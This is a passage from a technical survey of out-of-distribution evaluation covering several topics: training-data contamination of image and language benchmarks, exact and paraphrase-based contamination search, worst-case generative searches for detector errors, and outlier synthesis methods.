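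The problem mainly affects tests that show familiar objects in an unfamiliar form. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 drawings of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-C applies distortions such as noise, blur and JPEG compression to ImageNet's photographs. All these images are inliers by label, since a drawing of a dog still shows a dog, and only their appearance is supposed to be new. ImageNet contains few drawings, but web-scale training data probably contains millions, so a model trained on that data may score well simply because it was trained on similar images.

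Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain a test image or a near-copy, from *domain contamination*, where they contain other images in the style of the test. An earlier study had removed from LAION the images most similar to several test sets, and models trained on the rest still did well on drawings. But at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or other *renditions*.

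### Removing the test domain from the training data

Removing a whole style from 200 million images requires an automatic filter. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep their fine texture, renditions have flat or simplified texture, and ambiguous images mix the two or consist mainly of text. The team trained a classifier on 13,000 of these images, used 3,000 to set its threshold and kept 3,000 for testing.

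They set the classifier's threshold so that, among the images used to choose it, 98% of those accepted as natural were natural. At that threshold, the classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images. Removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M left 200 million images, and the classifier kept 56.7 million of them, which form a dataset called LAION-Natural.

On the test images, precision was 95%, not 98%. Neither figure gives the contamination of LAION-Natural directly, because both groups contain equal numbers of the three kinds of image and LAION does not. The test results imply that the classifier accepts 44% of natural images and about 1.16% of the others. If a share s of LAION is natural, the contamination is

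(1 − s) · 0.0116 / [ (1 − s) · 0.0116 + s · 0.44 ]

In the hand-labelled sample, s is 49%, and the classifier's estimate is 61%. These values put the contamination between 1.7% and 2.7%, or roughly 1 to 1.5 million images. Many of these are probably ambiguous, and a second classifier, built to spot renditions, will have removed some by overriding the first. But if even one in twenty is a clear drawing, LAION-Natural still contains about as many drawings as ImageNet-Sketch.

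Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the filtered data to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They also cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers, because some contained the wrong kind of image. For example, 101 of the 1,000 images they labelled from a set of paintings were natural images. The table gives accuracy on the cleaned tests for training sets of equal size.

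| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them falls by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. On most rendition tests, accuracy with the filtered training set stayed at around 0.4 times accuracy with the random one, from 4 million training images to 57 million. Any renditions that slipped through the filter probably raised the 17.8%, so a perfect filter would probably show a larger drop. Removing renditions also changes how often each object appears in training, a confounder the researchers did not control for.

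*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) avoided the filter by combining datasets whose images were already sorted by style. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, and also adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. Training on related styles can therefore provide part of the gain that would come from training on the removed style.

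The sorting by style was also imperfect. Some of the photographs came from DomainNet-Real, and when Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 of its images, they found 111 renditions.

Contamination can raise or lower a score. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested on sketches of others, accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches only with the classes it had seen as sketches. When the added sketches instead showed objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

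### Distortions the web is unlikely to contain

Retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for a model whose training data are secret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, instead looked for distortions too strange to be common on the web. They took 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six distortions at five strengths, which gave 131,040 images:

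- **Mosaic** divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly tilted strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
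- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the cells of a 14-by-14 grid in an alternating pattern.

The evidence that the new distortions are missing from LAION is indirect. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, and easily found similar images. This shows that LAION contains the older distortions, but it doesn't establish that the new ones are absent.

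Models also do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. To test whether the new distortions hide the object, Li and colleagues trained one model further on 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The distorted images evidently keep enough information to identify the object, and the model's earlier training cannot have taught it much about these distortions. This is the strongest evidence that the distortions are absent from web-scale training data, but it doesn't rule out a few thousand such images among billions.

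Finally, they compared the datasets by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the mean and covariance of their neural network features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

A large distance does not show that two supports are disjoint. With a single feature, the distance is (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)². Suppose the training values are uniform between 0 and 10. A test set spread evenly between 9 and 10 lies entirely inside that range but has a distance of 27. The distance is only 4.9 for a test set with half its values at −0.1 and half at 10.1, all of which are outside the range.

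Li and colleagues aimed for distortions with a low probability, which is a weaker condition than zero probability. Their glitch effect was inspired by a program that anyone could download in 2020, and some of its users have presumably posted the results. Photographic mosaics are also a common poster design.

To provide a human comparison, 19 participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of the 16 classes. The table gives the best result among 18 models for each distortion.

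| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% overall, close to the best person.

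These results are hard to interpret without knowing what was in the training data. Li and colleagues argue that when a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test isn't outside its training distribution. The same reasoning applies to the 98.6% on the checkerboard.

The high scores on shapes and stickers may have a different source. Li and colleagues suggest that some models benefit from masked image modelling, a training method in which the model learns to fill in hidden parts of each picture. If so, the training procedure produced something like the distortion, and no search of the image files could have revealed it.

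### Searching a text corpus for an exact string

A string of characters either occurs in a stored text or doesn't, so anyone who has a language model's training text can check this kind of absence exactly. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, do so for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. Their method uses a suffix array, which lists in alphabetical order every piece of the text that runs from some position to the end. For the toy string aabaca, the order is

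a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca

Every string that occurs in the text is the beginning of at least one of these pieces. A program looking for "ac" goes to where that string would be in the list and finds "aca". "bc" would be between "baca" and "ca", but neither begins with "bc", so it doesn't occur in the text. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens.

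*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes all the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a language model whose developers published everything they trained it on, from pre-training to the last stage of fine-tuning. It marks long passages in the model's responses that occur word for word in the training data, taking about 4.5 seconds per response on average. If a string is absent, the search returns an empty range, and the neighbouring index entries show how much of the string's beginning does occur.

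An empty range proves that this exact token sequence is not in the indexed data. The data could still contain the same sentence with different capitalization, or the same characters split into different tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second problem by indexing raw bytes, but its search is still case-sensitive.

They used it to look for test questions in about 35 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. Their program cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occur in the corpus. A question is "clean" if fewer than 20% do, so even a clean question can share some strings with the corpus. The table gives the share of dirty questions in a general-knowledge test (MMLU), a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME).

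| Test | The Pile, text up to 2020 | DCLM-baseline, up to 2022 | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The competition questions are missing from the two older corpora because they were written after those corpora were collected. Using a test newer than the training data is the simplest way to keep its questions out of that data, but this works only until someone trains a model on a later crawl.

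### Paraphrases and translations

Suppose a test includes the question "A baker sells 12 loaves an hour. How many does she sell in 5 hours?" and the training corpus contains the sentence "In five hours, a shop that sells a dozen loaves every hour will sell 60." The longest string they share is the word "loaves" with a space on each side. A French translation of the question would share little more than the numerals with the English original. An exact search would correctly find no match for the question, even though the corpus contains the problem and its answer.

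*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports a search for any run of eight consecutive units of text shared with a test question, but acknowledges that this search misses paraphrased and translated questions. In program code, renaming the variables can be enough to hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that each new name interrupts the match, leaving OLMoTrace with short fragments that many documents share.

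Translations now enter training data in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token machine-translated corpus in 36 languages, whose developers did not remove test questions before releasing it. A test question in the source text could therefore reappear in dozens of languages, where a search for the English string would miss it.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such rewordings are in the open training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. They searched all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pre-training data. For each test question, they retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A language model then judged whether each text posed the same task or supplied the idea needed to solve it.

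Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, but one uses a loop and the other calls itself. Seven standard filters, most of them based on matching text, together caught only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. For CodeForces, the five filters that applied caught 10.9%.

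Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate in a hand-labelled sample. But the judge also flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, and false alarms add up over the 100 comparisons made for each problem. If each comparison had an independent 1.4% chance of a false alarm, 76% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did.

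A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many false alarms, but the CodeForces figure is a safe lower bound only if very few remained. The MBPP result is more secure because about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

The same study found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test set. Olmo's developers have since corrected this. An exact search would have caught the copies, but it protects a test only if someone runs it on every part of the training data.

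Rewordings of some test questions also help models answer other questions that have no duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed the new versions into fine-tuning data, with four per 10,000 examples for each question. In three models, accuracy on the other half of the test was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. As with the drawings in LAION, removing copies of the test questions would not have been enough.

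Filters based on meaning can catch some of what string matching misses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared its post-training data with 30 tests, using embeddings as one of two signals to pick out suspicious samples. The filtering removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 6.0% of the test questions. The paper checked the method on artificial paraphrases and translations, but this measures only how well it finds the kinds of rewording its developers thought to generate.

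### Absence from a corpus and absence from a distribution

A search of a model's complete training data settles whether the model was trained on a particular string. The corpus corresponds to the protected file in negative selection, where the stored strings are all the inliers. Anyone with the same corpus and matching rule can repeat the search and get the same answer.

The corpus is only a sample if the question is whether the process that produced it could also have produced the string. Suppose a string chosen in advance appears in none of the 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. By the 3/n bound, we can then be 95% confident that the probability of a new document containing the string is below about one in a billion. This assumes that the documents are independent draws from a process that doesn't change, but web pages contain text copied from one another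 and the web changes every day. The GSM8K questions were almost entirely absent from DCLM-baseline, and a few years later 5.5% of them appeared in a single crawl.

It is easy to write a question that no corpus contains, but the task it tests may still be familiar. For example, there are about 10^40 ways to ask for the product of two 20-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen one is almost certainly new, yet any large corpus contains plenty of multiplication.

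Showing that a task, a meaning or a style is absent requires a classifier, and measuring the classifier's errors accurately requires reliable labels. When two more annotators relabelled the 3,000 test images for the LAION filter, the majority label differed from the original on 7% of them. The filter's precision for natural images was still 95% under the new labels, so the disagreements probably concern borderline pictures. An exact search of a corpus has no borderline cases, because each item either meets the matching rule or doesn't.

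## Searching a generated family of outliers for a detector's worst error

A detector can flag every outlier in a fixed test set and still accept a similar one outside it. For example, it may flag all 26,032 pictures of house numbers in the SVHN test set but accept a house number at a slightly different angle. Such sets have also become too easy to distinguish the best detectors from one another. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that a Vision Transformer scored above 99.5% AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and warns that near-perfect scores can make detectors look more robust than they are.

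Evaluation via Generation, a method by Yoon and colleagues, replaces the fixed set with a family of outliers that a program can generate without limit, then searches the family for the image that a detector accepts most confidently. The method has a 2021 precursor, *Adversarial Distributions Against Out-of-Distribution Detectors*.

Searching for a detector's worst error requires a much purer set of outliers than scoring it on a fixed test set, because a few hidden inliers barely change the score but can determine the result of the search.

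### Families of transformed and generated outliers

The family comes from a generator g, a function that turns a short list of numbers z, called the code, into an image. A *variation model* is the set of all images that g can produce as z ranges over a bounded set Z:

T_g = { g(z) : z in Z }

Yoon and colleagues built three of them.

| Variation model | Numbers in z | What z controls |
|---|---|---|
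| Affine | 5 | rotation up to 45° either way, shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, scaling by 0.9 to 1.5, slant up to 30° |
| Colour | 4 | brightness and contrast from half to one and a half times the original, saturation from none to double, any change of hue |
| GAN | 64 | everything in the picture |

The affine and colour models start from a known outlier, so each house number has its own family of tilted or recoloured versions. The third model uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Yoon and colleagues trained one StyleGAN2 on SVHN and another on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The third model's code is a point on the surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions, and nearly every code gives a new house number or face. Neither StyleGAN2 was trained on CIFAR-10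 photographs, whereas other constructions use generators trained on inliers.

Earlier robustness tests mostly searched a *pixel ball*, which contains every image that differs from a known outlier by at most a small amount in each colour value. With a limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each value changes by less than three of the 256 levels in a stored image. The changes look like faint noise, so the ball contains no house number at a new angle or in a new colour.

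### Turning the search into sampling

Let f(x) be the detector's score, with higher values for more outlying inputs. The worst error in the family is the image with the lowest score, so the task is to find the z that minimises f(g(z)). Yoon and colleagues assume that the tester can see only the detector's scores.

A simple method is to change one number in z at a time and keep any change that lowers the score. This often ends in a dead end, where every small change raises the score although a much lower one exists elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues instead draw codes at random from what they call an *adversarial distribution*, which has density

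p_f(z) = exp(−f(g(z)) / T) / C

where C is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the distribution favours low scores. As T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the lowest score. Yoon and colleagues used T = 1 and rescaled each detector's scores so that their standard deviation on inliers was 1. An image whose score is one standard deviation lower therefore has e, or about 2.7, times the density.

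Nobody can calculate C, because that would require the score of every image in the family. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm doesn't need it:

1. Pick a random starting code z.
2. Propose a new code z′ by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Generate the image g(z′) and run the detector on it.
4. Move to z′ with probability A, and otherwise stay at z.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the lowest-scoring image of the whole chain.

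The value of A follows from a balance condition. If the chain is to visit codes in proportion to p_f, it should move from z to z′ as often as from z′ to z:

p_f(z) · q(z′ | z) · A(z → z′) = p_f(z′) · q(z | z′) · A(z′ → z)

Here q is the density of the proposal. Gaussian noise is as likely to lead from z to z′ as back again, so q cancels. The condition then holds if A is the ratio of the two densities, capped at 1. The constant C cancels in that ratio too, which leaves

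A(z → z′) = min{ 1, exp( [ f(g(z)) − f(g(z′)) ] / T ) }

The chain always accepts a move to a lower score. It accepts a rise of one standard deviation 37% of the time and a rise of three standard deviations 5% of the time, which lets it escape local minima.

The appendix of the 2022 paper reverses the difference, giving it as the new energy minus the old. Since the main text uses the detector's score as the energy, the printed rule would accept every move to a higher score, and the chain would drift towards the images that the detector flags most easily. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a search in that direction could hardly have produced the large drops in the results.

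### What the search found

Yoon and colleagues tested more than a dozen detectors trained on CIFAR-10. For each detector and variation model, they ran 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps. In the affine and colour models, each chain started from a different test image. They then computed AUROC using the lowest-scoring image from each chain as outliers and 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs as inliers.

At the speeds the paper lists for one graphics processor, a detector trained with outlier exposure takes half an hour to run the 10 million evaluations. CSI, which combines several distances between features learned without labels, takes about three days.

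The table shows six of the detectors on SVHN. ATOM and GOOD are classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. NAE compresses an image, rebuilds it, and uses the error in the rebuilt image as its score.

| Detector | Unchanged images | Pixel ball | Affine | Colour | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
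| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| NAE | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 |

The first four detectors score within 0.005 of one another on the unchanged images, but their scores range from 0.893 to 0.169 under the GAN model. Resistance to one kind of change also poorly predicted resistance to another. ATOM's score barely fell in the pixel ball but dropped to 0.616 under the GAN model. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI withstood the affine and colour changes because its training used similar ones. On CelebA, the GAN model reduced CSI's score from 0.890 to 0.484.

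The failures had recognisable patterns. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images, which explains its poor result under colour changes. One detector accepted generated faces with a particular expression, and another repeatedly accepted images of blonde white women.

These scores do not measure how often a detector fails in ordinary use. If one generated house number in a thousand fooled a detector, a chain of 2,000 independent draws would include at least one such image 86% of the time. A detector can therefore have an AUROC of 0.620 after the search and still rarely fail on randomly chosen house numbers.

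The search also missed some errors. On CelebA, CSI scored 0.892 under the affine model and 0.890 on the unchanged photographs. Each unchanged photograph belongs to its own affine family, so a complete search over the same photographs would have found a score no higher than 0.890. In theory, an endless chain gets arbitrarily close to the lowest score, but a chain of 2,000 steps is not guaranteed to. If the family contains no inliers, the true worst-case score can only be lower than the reported one.

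The comparison shows that detectors with nearly equal scores on a fixed test can still differ greatly. All of these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

### MinRank

For the GAN model, Yoon and colleagues also report the worst image from 1,000 chains. Its *MinRank* is the number of CIFAR-10 test photographs, out of 10,000, that the detector scores as less outlying than the image. A detector that ranks every outlier above every inlier gets 10,000. A MinRank of zero means that the detector scores at least one outlier as less outlying than every test photograph.

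| Detector | MinRank, SVHN test images | MinRank, GAN search |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 8,208 | 6,866 |
| ATOM | 6,203 | 1,522 |
| Outlier exposure | 5,636 | 1,774 |
| GOOD | 2,141 | 1,609 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69 | 2 |
| NAE | 11 | 0 |

MinRank is the fraction of inliers a detector would have to flag in order to reject every outlier in the test. To reject all the SVHN test images, CSI would have to flag about 18% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and outlier exposure about 44%. To reject everything the search found, they would have to flag 31% and 82%. Even the SVHN figures look much worse than AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, because AUROC is an average over all pairs of inliers and outliers, which a few bad errors hardly affect.

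A finite search can miss the lowest MinRank too. For the SNGP detector, the ordinary CelebA test photographs gave a MinRank of 8, but the search through generated faces found nothing lower than 13. Either the generator cannot produce a face like the one that gave the 8, or the chains never reached such a face.

### Do the errors transfer?

Yoon and colleagues then ran each detector on the images that the others had missed. NAE and the Mahalanobis detector also missed the other detectors' worst cases. Detectors with similar designs, such as the classifiers trained on extra outliers, were more likely to share errors. CSI and outlier exposure, which work in different ways, each detected the other's worst cases.

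That each detector rejected the other's worst cases is also some evidence that those images are outliers and not contamination. If the worst cases for outlier exposure were inliers, a good detector should have accepted them, but CSI rejected them, though CSI could be wrong. Shared errors are harder to interpret, because two detectors may accept an image through a common weakness or because it is an inlier.

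Weak transfer makes it risky to use outliers found by searching against one detector as a permanent test for all detectors. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) argues that scores on ImageNet-O, a set designed to fool the classifier ResNet-50, don't reflect how well other models detect outliers. Evaluation via Generation avoids this problem by running a new search for every detector, but each detector is then tested on different images.

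### Why the search needs exactly zero inliers

Suppose a small share c of a generated family consists of inliers, and a perfect detector scores every true outlier above every inlier. On a random sample from the family, the detector's AUROC is 1 − c/2, as with any contaminated test set.

Now let each chain make m independent draws from the family and report the lowest score. If k of the draws are inliers, the lowest score belongs to one of them. Suppose these inliers are distributed like the CIFAR-10 test photographs. A test photograph and the k inliers are then equally likely to have the lowest score among them, so the test photograph scores below all the others with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over k gives an AUROC of

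[ 1 − (1 − c)^(m+1) ] / [ (m + 1) · c ]

The same formula gives the expected MinRank when m is the total number of draws across all the chains and the result is multiplied by 10,000. The table uses the numbers of chains and steps from the experiments.

| Share of inliers in the family | AUROC, random sample | AUROC, lowest of 2,000 draws | Expected MinRank, 2 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
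| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9999995 | 0.999 | about 4,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999995 | 0.990 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.906 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.432 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 | 0.050 | less than 1 |

If one in a hundred of the generated outliers is actually an inlier, a perfect detector's score drops by 0.005 on a random sample but falls nearly to zero under the search. Even one inlier in a million cuts the detector's expected MinRank by more than half.

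Successive images in a real chain resemble one another, so 2,000 steps cover less of the family than 2,000 independent draws would. But the chain also favours low scores, and a good detector gives inliers low scores, so the better the detector, the more strongly the search is pulled towards inliers. Suppose inliers fill one ten-thousandth of the code space, and the detector scores them 10 standard deviations below everything else. At T = 1, the adversarial distribution weights each inlier e^10, or about 22,000, times as heavily as any other point, which gives the inliers a total probability of 69%. If the detector separated the groups by only 5 standard deviations, that probability would be 1.5%.

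More steps make the search more likely to reach an inlier. If g is continuous and maps some code to a point in the interior of the support, it also maps all sufficiently similar codes to inliers. These codes form a pocket of positive volume, and a chain that runs forever will enter it with probability 1. Any positive amount of contamination therefore matters if the search can run indefinitely.

A detector that mistakenly flagged every inlier in the pocket would keep a high MinRank, while the perfect detector's MinRank would fall.

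Some conclusions from a search hold even if the family is contaminated. If a person confirms that a low-scoring image shows a house number, the detector has made a real error. A high MinRank is also informative, because hidden inliers would tend to lower it. Low scores that nobody has checked by eye can mislead, as can rankings of detectors based on them.

### How much inspection and scores can establish

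Yoon and colleagues write that choosing g carefully can ensure that every image in the family is an outlier. They set the limits on the affine changes by hand.

Every image in the family has to lie outside the closed support of the training distribution. As with single points, it is not enough for the family to have probability zero. A smooth family with 64 parameters has no volume in 3,072 dimensions, so a CIFAR-10 distribution with a density would give it probability zero even if every image in it were a perfect CIFAR-10 photograph.

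For the affine and colour changes, we can argue that outliers stay outliers without inspecting individual images. Suppose that a change can be undone, and that undoing it always turns an inlier into another inlier. Then the change can never turn an outlier, such as a house number, into an inlier, because undoing it would turn that inlier back into an outlier.

If the support is defined by what images show, the second condition is plausible, since a photograph of a horse still shows a horse after a tilt. The first condition fails for some of the changes, because removing all saturation permanently erases the colours and large shifts push part of the picture out of the frame. For those images, the guarantee depends on someone's judgement that the digit is still there. A shift of at most 10 pixels keeps the centre of a 32-pixel picture in view, so part of a centred digit should remain. Halving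 the contrast of an already faint digit is riskier. The search may favour such images, because the likelihood models and the plain autoencoder in the test gave their lowest scores to blurry pictures with large areas of a single colour.

The GAN has no known outlier to return to, so the argument doesn't apply to it. When Yoon and colleagues sampled it in the usual way, its outputs looked almost like real house numbers and faces. It produced noise only during the searches, and they found no way to prevent this. A search can evidently reach rare parts of a generator's range that ordinary samples miss. Even if 1,000 random outputs included no inliers, the 3/n bound would still allow up to 0.3% of all outputs to be inliers, which is far too many for the search.

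The scores provide some evidence that the SVHN family contains very few typical CIFAR-10 photographs. CSI's MinRank was about 6,866, and a typical inlier would rank lower than that about 69% of the time. If the 2 million steps were independent draws and more than about two in a million were typical inliers, the search would probably have found a lower rank. If we count only the 1,000 random starting points, that threshold rises to about 0.4%. Neither calculation rules out unusual inliers that CSI would flag as outliers.

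The paper's appendix suggests that the search may have included a filter. It describes the program as rejecting a chain's final state if it lies outside a set called T_h, which the paper never explains. It also mentions binary classifiers and autoencoders used in the search, although the method as described has no step that uses them. The appendix takes the last image of each chain as the sample, whereas the main text takes the lowest-scoring one. These passages look left over from an earlier design, perhaps that of the 2021 precursor, in which a trained model decided which codes were allowed.

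If T_h was meant to keep inliers out, it could not have guaranteed zero inliers, because a classifier or autoencoder learns from a finite sample. Like negative selection, it might also have discarded the hardest outliers, which a worst-case search is supposed to find.

Inspecting the results is more practical. MinRank depends on one image per run, which a person can check in seconds. If that image is an inlier, the tester has to exclude the pocket of inliers around it and run the search again. Deleting the image alone is not enough, because the chains may have stayed in that pocket instead of searching the outliers.

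### Other worst-case tests

Yoon's doctoral thesis, *Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), presents the method as an attack on detectors. Much other work on attacks has been limited to small pixel changes. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues re-examined detectors designed to resist such changes, using a stronger attack and larger changes, and found that almost all did worse than random guessing. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 detectors that are added to a classifier after training.

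A house number is almost certainly still a house number after a small pixel change. But Azizmalayeri and colleagues also altered the inliers, and whether an altered inlier is still an inlier depends on the definition of an outlier.

The same question arises with larger changes. *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found transformations that preserve an image's content but still make leading detectors fail. According to the paper, this proves that the detectors had not learned robust features from the inliers, and training on such transformations is unlikely to solve the problem because there are infinitely many of them.

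*Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) tested factory inspection systems that mark the defective pixels in photographs of products. Even a harmless change such as rotation can leave artificial marks in a picture's corners that look like defects, so the study rotated only objects on plain matte backgrounds. The score varied by up to 10% with the angle for some objects, such as capsules, and by up to 15% with changes of hue for pills and metal nuts.

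That test applied the same angle or hue to every image, whereas Yoon and colleagues searched for the worst change to each image separately. Searching separately can always do at least as much damage, because it can choose the shared angle or hue for every image if no other change is worse. The 10% and 15% figures therefore understate the damage an image-by-image search could find.

Labels are more reliable in the related task of detecting AI-generated images, because they depend only on where an image came from. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) searched an image generator's codes for images that would fool a detector. Given the prompt "a photo of a cat", the search succeeded from 164 of 200 random starting codes within 50 steps. Every image it produced was AI-generated, however realistic it looked, so the label was always correct. But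 a generated image could in principle match a real photograph pixel for pixel, so the supports of the two distributions may still overlap.

The successful codes did not form a separate cluster when the researchers plotted them beside the random ones. A three-dimensional plot can miss much of the structure in codes with 16,384 numbers, but the result suggests that small changes to ordinary codes are often enough to fool the detector.

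Some researchers now use worst-case outliers to train detectors. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) alters artificial outliers so that the detector scores them as less outlying, then trains the classifier on them. The paper reports better resistance to attacks with no loss of classification accuracy. Hidden inliers would do a different kind of harm in training, because the classifier would learn to assign low confidence to inputs it should recognise.

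## Generating outliers at the edge of the training data

Suppose all inliers lie between 0 and 1, and a detector learns to tell them from outliers at 10. Any cutoff between 1 and 10 fits the training data perfectly, so the detector may accept an input at 2. Outliers at 1.1 would force the cutoff to lie between 1 and 1.1. To teach a detector a tight boundary, researchers therefore want outliers just outside the training distribution's support.

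It is hardest to guarantee that outliers are outside the training distribution when they are near its edge. Suppose the largest training example is 0.95 but the distribution extends past 0.97. A builder who doesn't know the true limit may put outliers at 0.97, which is inside the support. Outliers at 10 would still be outside it even if the builder's estimate of the limit were badly wrong.

### From the boundary GAN to decoded features

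In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a generative adversarial network for this purpose, the boundary GAN. Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023), give its objective, which the generator G minimises and a second network D, the discriminator, maximises:

E[ ℓ(G(z)) ] + { E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ] }

Here ℓ measures how far the classifier's prediction for a generated image is from an even spread over the classes. Minimising it favours images that the classifier cannot confidently assign to a class. The braces contain the ordinary GAN objective, which favours images that look like training data. In it, D(x) is the estimated probability that x is a real training image. Together, the two terms are meant to produce images from a low-density part of the training distribution.

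The GAN part penalizes disjoint supports. With the best possible discriminator, this part equals 2·JS − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. JS is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. The penalty is therefore highest when the generator produces no inliers, so any separation has to come from ℓ.

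In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the boundary GAN had an average FPR95 of 55.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. A 2019 method by Vernekar and colleagues, which also generates boundary data, reached 26.7% and 73.5%.

Later methods worked with *features*, the numbers a network computes for an image just before its final classification layer. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) describes the main ones. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), from 2022, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples unlikely points from it. Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS), from 2023, does not assume a Gaussian. It adds noise to training features that have few close neighbours and uses rejection sampling to choose among the results. DREAM-OOD, also from 2023, samples unlikely points in a feature space tied to the class names. A diffusion model, which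 turns noise into a picture step by step, then decodes each point into a realistic image.

### Rare inliers past a likelihood cutoff

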